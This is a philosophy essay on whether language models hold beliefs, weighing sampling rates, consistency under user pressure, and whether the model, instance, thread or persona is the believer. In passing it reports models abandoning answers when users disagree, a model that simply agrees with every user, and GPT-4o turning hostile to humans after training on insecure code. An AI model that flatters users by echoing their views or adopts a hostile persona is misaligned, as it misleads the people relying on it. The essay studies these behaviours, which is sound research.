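
A 70 per cent chance of "yes" means odds of 7 to 3. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 49 to 9, so the model would output "yes" 84 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 2 the rate would be 60 per cent, and as the temperature approaches 0 it approaches 100 per cent. The weights and the question are the same throughout, and confidence in a fact about chemistry should not depend on how a separate program samples words.

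A person with a credence of 0.7 in P wouldn't say yes in 70 conversations out of 100 and no in the other 30. If she had to answer yes or no and wanted to be right, she would say yes every time. Her uncertainty would show in her bets. Offered one bet worth taking at any probability above 50 per cent and another worth taking only above 80 per cent, she would always accept the first and refuse the second. A model that is certain of P in 70 conversations and certain that P is false in the other 30 would accept both bets in the 70 and refuse both in the 30. The 70 per cent describes the hundred conversations together, and the model doesn't have a credence of 0.7 in any of them.

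Degrees of belief should also change with evidence as Bayes' rule requires. If the model learns something that is twice as likely if P is true as if P is false, its odds on P should double from 7:3 to 14:3, a credence of 0.82. Chen, Jörke and colleagues found in *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* that models' probabilistic beliefs don't reliably follow rules of this kind.

The rate can still be evidence about a credence. People hold on more firmly to what they are more sure of, and *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a related test: on average, a model shouldn't defer to users more often when it is more confident. Huang and Zhang found results that roughly fit this on the moral stories. The share of verdicts changed by a contrary opinion was about 40 percentage points higher when at least four of the model's 21 original answers had differed from the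 majority than when all 21 agreed. With a rate of 70 per cent, about six of 21 would differ, so the model in the example is probably easy to sway. But to show that it has a credence of 0.7, an observer would need its bets and stated probabilities, as in Smolin and Wilder's experiment.

### When the pattern is agreement with the user

Interpretivists can use Dennett's compression test to measure how much the ascription "it believes P" shortens a record of the model's answers. Recording a yes-or-no answer normally takes one bit. Using binary entropy, expecting yes saves 0.12 bits per answer if the model says yes 70 per cent of the time, and 0.71 bits if it says yes 95 per cent of the time. Over 100 answers, the saving at 70 per cent is about 12 bits, but stating how many of the 100 were yes takes almost seven bits. So the pattern at 70 per cent is barely worth describing, while the one at 95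 per cent looks like good evidence of a belief.

That impression can be entirely wrong. Imagine a model that always agrees with the user. If 70 of 100 users tell it that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese, it will say yes 70 times, and if 95 do, it will say yes 95 times.

| Users who think P | Bits saved per answer by expecting "yes" | Bits saved per answer by expecting agreement with the user |
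|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 1 |

An observer who knows each user's opinion can predict every answer, because the model agrees with the user whether or not P is true. If all the users knew some chemistry, the model would look like a perfectly consistent believer in P. So neither a high rate of yes answers nor perfect predictability is enough for a belief that P.

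For a dispositionalist, a model that agrees with every user lacks a disposition typical of someone who believes P, which is to tell people who deny P that they are mistaken. An interpretivist has to look for the beliefs and desires that best predict the model's behavior across a range of users. These might be a belief that the current user thinks P and a desire to agree with her, in which case the model still has a belief, but about the user. If the model only repeated opinions, we could predict its behavior as easily as a thermostat's, without ascribing any beliefs or desires to it.

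No current model is quite like this, and Claude Opus 5 was very far from it on the moral stories. But Huang and Zhang found another predictable pattern that isn't a belief. They asked some models both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. Someone with a settled view should say yes to one question and no to the other. Under pressure, several models became more likely to say no to either question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the largest shift towards "no", 26.4 percentage points, when the user claimed to be certain. An observer who had asked only whether the action was wrong could have mistaken this for a change of moral opinion.

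The remedy is to vary the things that should make no difference to the belief. For P, these include the user's opinion, the order of the answers and whether "yes" or "no" expresses P. An interpreter who correctly predicts that the model will say cobalt in all these conditions has much better evidence than one who has asked the question the same way a thousand times.

### Whether a core of consistency is enough

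Chalmers considers the objection that language models behave too erratically to have even quasi-beliefs. He replies that "a core of consistency" is enough for interpretation to begin. Models may lack quasi-beliefs in areas where they are inconsistent, but he thinks experience with current models suggests that this core is large enough to support many quasi-beliefs.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that unstable dispositions on some topics rule out belief on every topic. It doesn't require models to be consistent on the same topics as people.

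One could object that a consistent core itself misleads people. Users who see a model behave like a believer in familiar situations expect it to do so in others, and are surprised when it fails in a way no person would. On this view, it would be safer to describe what the model does in each kind of situation and avoid the word "belief", which suggests the rest of the human pattern.

Some of the evidence supports the objection. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all 21 times that it was acceptable to clean a wound with water, but changed its verdict after the user disagreed in a single line. On stories where its verdicts had been unanimous, it changed its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often after a contrary opinion than after no comment. GPT-5.2 kept its position through 65 turns, but a friendlier persona was enough to make it unstable about the Moon landings. In both cases, an observer who measured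 consistency in one setting would have overestimated it in another.

But the objection goes too far if it rules out ever extending an ascription to new situations. Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions in a new domain from what they had learned in others, and in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, the models' tool choices followed what they said. Describing each situation separately would also give up the main advantage of ascribing beliefs, which is being able to predict what we haven't yet seen.

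Chalmers is therefore right that a core of stable dispositions can justify ascribing a belief, provided the interpreter has tested how far that core extends. It is reasonable to say that a model believes cobalt is two places to the right of manganese if it gives the right answer however users phrase the question and uses it correctly in calculations. But if the same model abandons the answer as soon as a user disagrees, saying that it believes this will mislead anyone who plans to argue with it.

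### Human inconsistency as a standard

People are inconsistent too, which is why Schwitzgebel doesn't want the standard for belief\* to be too strict. But nobody has shown that people's lapses are comparable to those of models. Sokol and colleagues did not test people in the same conversations. They predict that people would concede the argument but keep their belief more often than models, and that those who gave in would do so for more varied reasons.

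It would be hard to make such a comparison fair. An observer can ask a model the same question in 100 separate conversations, none of which leaves any trace in the others. A person would remember her first answer and probably repeat it. Models also tend to stand by an answer that is already in the conversation. On the moral stories, every model changed its earlier verdict less often than it would have if it had simply answered afresh. So a rate of 70 in 100 separate conversations can make a model look less steady than it would seem to someone talking to it. Pressure raises the opposite problem, because a person can leave long before the twenty-fifth objection. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 did announce at one point that it was ending the conversation.)

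We also criticise people for being inconsistent, because we think their beliefs ought to fit together. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether norms of this kind apply to language models at all. A dispositionalist can leave that question open, because she can work out how far a model departs from the profile for a belief without deciding whether the departure is a fault.

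Human inconsistency is a fair standard for language models if we compare the same kinds of instability, not just the number of changed answers. Suppose a shopkeeper tells each customer whatever that customer already thinks about whether a ladder is safe. To find out whether he believes it is safe, we would check whether he climbs it himself. His answers would be poor evidence, even if he usually said it was safe, because they depend on what each customer thinks. The fact that everyone contradicts themselves sometimes wouldn't change this.

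## Which thing has the beliefs: the model, the conversation or the character

It is not obvious whether a language model is one believer or many. Suppose again that a model says cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table in 70 conversations, and says iron is in another 30. These answers are inconsistent if they all come from one believer, but if each conversation has its own believer, all 100 may be consistent. Some of the apparent inconsistency in models' beliefs could therefore come from attributing those beliefs to the wrong subject.

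### The candidates

An instance is a model together with the text in its context window. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call this a virtual instance, to distinguish it from a physical instance, which is a machine running the model. They discuss both, along with several other things that might have a chatbot's beliefs.

| Candidate | What it is | Its dispositions | How long it lasts |
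|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights and the architecture that uses them | Tendencies that appear in conversation after conversation, such as naming Paris as the capital of France | Until developers retrain or retire it |
| Physical instance | One machine running the model | Those of every conversation it is processing | While the machine runs the model |
| Instance | The model running on one conversation, on any machines | The model's, as altered by the conversation so far, such as naming the user's hotel | Until the conversation ends or another model takes over |
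| Thread | A chain of instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the last | Those that survive any change of model | Until the conversation ends |
| Persona | A stable character that a model can adopt more than once | Those typical of the character, such as the usual assistant's helpfulness | For part of a conversation, or wherever the character appears |

### Threads and changes of model

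Chalmers asks what a user is talking to when she talks to a chatbot. As Beckmann and Butlin report his criteria, it should be a single system that really processes her words and produces the replies. It should last through the conversation and have coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have.

The model is a poor candidate by these standards. It is an abstract function that stays the same whatever the user says, and it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs fits. A machine is also a poor candidate, because it may handle many users at once, and the company may send one user's messages to machines in New York, then Texas, then California. An instance can span all those machines. But a service may also switch models during a conversation, for example to one that reasons at greater length, and the user still seems to be talking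 to the same interlocutor after the switch.

Chalmers therefore favours the thread, a series of instances in which each one after the first receives the previous one's conversation as context. He compares this link to memory. He also draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which some people have one personality at work and another at home. Someone who thinks a person is a living body will count each of them as one person, while someone who thinks memories and desires matter more may count two. Congdon quotes Chalmers as sympathising with the second, psychological view for both humans and AI.

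The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing lasts through a conversation except the transcript, so the persisting interlocutor is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin answer that much more than a transcript connects the model's processing steps. As the network processes each token, it stores numbers that its attention heads can look up later. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it add a second line that rhymed. They found that the model already had a representation of "rabbit" before it began the new line, and that this representation influenced each word until the line ended in "a starving rabbit".

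The same example leads Beckmann and Butlin to prefer instances to threads. A different model can't use the stored numbers, so it has to compute its own from the transcript. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model might aim for "habit" instead. Another machine running the same model would recompute almost exactly the same numbers, so the plan would stay the same.

They say that this argument works at least if representationalism is true. A dispositionalist can't treat the loss of inner representations as the end of a believer, so she has to ask what happens to the dispositions. If the user has named her hotel, both models can keep using the name, and both will say that Paris is the capital of France. But suppose a service switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 after Sonnet 4.6 had judged one of Huang and Zhang's moral stories. The user could then change the verdict much more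 easily than before the switch by disagreeing with it, without offering new evidence. So a thread can have beliefs, but only those that all its successive models would maintain.

### From role play to personas

Users often feel that they are talking to a character. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make these systems seem more human than they are. He later described chatbots as playing roles, with the model as a simulator and the characters it produces as simulacra. His *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes a set of simulacra "in superposition", meaning roughly that many characters fit the text so far and each new word rules some of them out. On this view, a chatbot's claim about manganese might no more express a belief than an actor's line does.

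Shanahan did not mean this verdict to be permanent. He was wary of ascribing beliefs to a simple chatbot partly because it can't find out facts about the world, such as whether a pot is full of water. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says we need less caution as developers let a system take in images, retrieve web pages or run code. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* adds that a longer life and a lasting memory could narrow the gap between role play and authentic desires. By Shanahan's standard, then, we can speak more literally of a coding agent's beliefs about the code it is working on.

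The comparison with acting also requires an actor who plays the character. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) imagine a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict the Queen's behaviour from her beliefs and desires. But he can predict it at least as well by thinking about Roberta, who knows what the Queen is like and wants the game to continue. Thinking about Roberta also helps him predict what she does when she steps out of character. An interpretivist therefore has no reason to count the two characters as minds in addition to the two players.

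Roberta, the actor who spent her life praising plaid dungarees, had beliefs and wishes apart from her role. Keeling and Street argue that there is no such actor behind a chatbot's character. Several models may produce one character's replies, and even a single model, outside its usual dialogues, may produce text that makes no sense as the expression of a mind. They conclude that an interpretivist can plausibly ascribe beliefs to the character itself.

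Evidence also suggests that some characters are lasting features of a model. When researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, it began to express hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the model already had the makings of an "evil" persona, which the training activated. They also describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as each of 275 characters. The models' activations for these characters varied most along a dimension that ran from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon.

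Long conversations can push a model away from the assistant's end of this scale toward a persona that claims to be conscious, which Chalmers calls Aura. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation of this kind with Qwen 3 32B and moved the numbers stored for the model's earlier replies toward the assistant's end. They asked it ten times who it was. The unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a "language model" every time, although the text of the conversation was the same. This small, preliminary experiment suggests that a persona persists partly through the model's stored record of its earlier replies.

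Playing a role doesn't always change a model's persona. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) found that models could play historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. Training that made a model broadly hostile changed those representations more. So a model playing Charles Darwin may have much the same beliefs as usual, and a user could test this by asking for real help with a problem in genetics.

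Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways of identifying a believer by its persona. On the instance-persona view, the believer is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, it is whatever in the model produces that persona, wherever it appears. If a user loses her account and gets the same model to produce Aura again, the model-persona view implies she has found the same Aura. It also implies one believer can hold contradictory beliefs, since two users might tell Aura incompatible things about a recent event. Beckmann and Butlin find this no stranger than one person believing different things at different times. They regard the instance view and both persona views as serious candidates, but admit the evidence for distinct personas is still limited.

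### Several trains of thought about one case

Smolin and Wilder measured how far beliefs vary between instances of the same model. They gave Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 cases to reason about, such as whether a player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf, without requiring a number. They sampled five separate passages of reasoning for each case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Each of the three domains had 30 cases, so each model gave 750 answers per domain.

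They then estimated how much of the variation among answers to the same case came from differences between the passages. Let B be the variance between the average answers that follow different passages, and W the variance among answers that follow the same passage. The share due to the passages is

B ÷ (B + W).

It was typically about 0.5, as it would be if, for example, the passages' averages had a standard deviation of ten percentage points and the answers after any one passage also had a standard deviation of ten points around their average.

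Smolin and Wilder also gave the model all sixteen of their earlier prompts after each passage. They used its probability reports to predict its decisions, and its decisions to predict its reports. Answers given after one passage usually helped predict answers given after a different passage about the same case. Predictions were generally better, sometimes by a large margin, when both sets of answers followed the same passage.

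These results support ascribing beliefs to both the model and its instances. In training, a model can learn that kidney disease is more common among older people, and all its instances start with that information. Each instance then reasons about a particular patient, and its conclusion depends partly on which words the sampling program draws. That conclusion belongs to the instance because it predicts the instance's decisions better than another instance's conclusion does.

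Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar case from the television series *Pantheon*, in which captors upload the mind of an engineer named Chanda, run several copies of him at once, and wipe their memories at the end of each day. They use the case to make the model-persona view easier to imagine, but it also shows how beliefs can exist at two levels. Every copy knows how to program, so we can say that Chanda does. If one copy finds a bug, only that copy believes the bug is there.

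The branching experiment doesn't show whether the shared beliefs belong to the model or to its assistant persona, because Smolin and Wilder did not compare personas. To find out, researchers could give the same cases to a model after it had drifted into the Aura persona. If its estimates stayed much the same, there would be little reason to attribute the beliefs to the assistant persona in particular.

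### Drawing the subject too narrowly

Congdon proposes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single tokens, because it may be possible to switch models after every token and still get a coherent reply. Congdon wanted to avoid assuming a continuity that isn't there, but someone eager to find beliefs could misuse such a narrow subject by assigning each answer to its own believer. No model would then ever be inconsistent. By the same reasoning, a coin would be a series of perfectly consistent believers, one for each toss. A model that gives in to every user would never change its mind, because each new answer would come from a new subject.

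The remedy, as with fragmentation, is for the interpreter to identify the subject without using the answers she wants to explain. She can identify an instance by its weights and its conversation, and a thread by where the company sent each transcript. She can't identify a persona as "the persona that believes in iron", because that description uses the answer. But researchers could measure how close a model is to the assistant's end of Lu and colleagues' scale before they ask about manganese, and then test whether that closeness predicts the answer.

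Different observers should also be able to test the same ascription of beliefs. Keeling and Street use the film *Cast Away*, in which a stranded man named Chuck treats a volleyball, Wilson, as a friend. If Chuck and his brother separately tried to predict Wilson's behaviour from its beliefs, nothing the ball did would make their predictions agree. A chatbot's replies, by contrast, can show two users that they have misjudged the same character. Ascribing beliefs to an additional subject must also improve the predictions, and ascribing them to the Ruthless Queen did not once Callum had taken Roberta into account.

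A subject of belief must last long enough for someone to test it, so it can't exist for only a single token. Believing something means being disposed to respond suitably to many possible events, and anything a user says to a language model adds to its text. A subject made up of the weights and one exact text could only produce the next token, and would end as soon as the user spoke. An instance must therefore remain the same subject as its text grows. Researchers can test even a short-lived instance by copying the conversation and putting a different question to each copy, as Smolin and Wilder did, though nobody can do this with a person's passing thought.

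Whatever has the beliefs should also be able to revise them in response to evidence. If a user pastes in a periodic table and the answer changes from iron to cobalt, this is a change of mind only if the same subject gave both answers. An instance can change its mind in this way, but the model's standing beliefs change only when developers retrain it. The model is therefore a reasonable subject for beliefs about stable facts, such as the periodic table, but a poor one for beliefs about facts that change often, such as which shops are open.

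### One person in two moods

A woman may say on a bad day that her friends dislike her, and on a good day that they are fond of her. Nobody concludes that she is two people. She remembers in one mood what she heard in the other, and if a friend explains a misunderstanding on a bad day, the explanation can still reassure her a week later. Suppose instead that two colleagues answer messages from one e-mail account without signing their names. Telling one that a meeting has moved doesn't inform the other, and knowing what one thinks may not help much in predicting what the other will say. Anyone writing to that address would do better to assume that two people are answering.

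By this standard, a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura has one believer. If the user told the assistant the name of her hotel, Aura can use it too. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this is a real drawback of the instance-persona view. They compare the drift to what happened to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories and is usually considered the same man. A defender of the instance-persona view can reply that Gage also kept his body, which matters less for language models, but this doesn't answer the point about memory.

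Two separate conversations with the same model are like two people with the same education. Both draw on what the model learned in training, but what a user says in one isn't available in the other unless the service has a memory that both use.

Mentioning a persona can still be useful when it affects a particular belief. If a model says it is conscious when speaking as Aura but denies it as the assistant, no single opinion on the subject fits the whole conversation. We can instead say what it believes in each persona, much as we can say what the woman thinks of her friends when she is unhappy. By contrast, the friendlier instructions that Sokol and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 seem only to have made it easier to talk out of its view about the Moon landings. We don't need a separate persona to explain that, just as we don't need a second self to explain why someone gives way more easily at parties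 than at work.

To investigate the thirty answers of "iron", an observer can copy one of those conversations several times just after the answer and ask each copy something different about manganese and its neighbours. If the copies consistently treat iron as the element two places to the right, and change their answer when she shows them a periodic table, that instance believed the element was iron, even though the model has no settled belief. If the copies disagree as much as the original hundred conversations did, the instance had no belief either.
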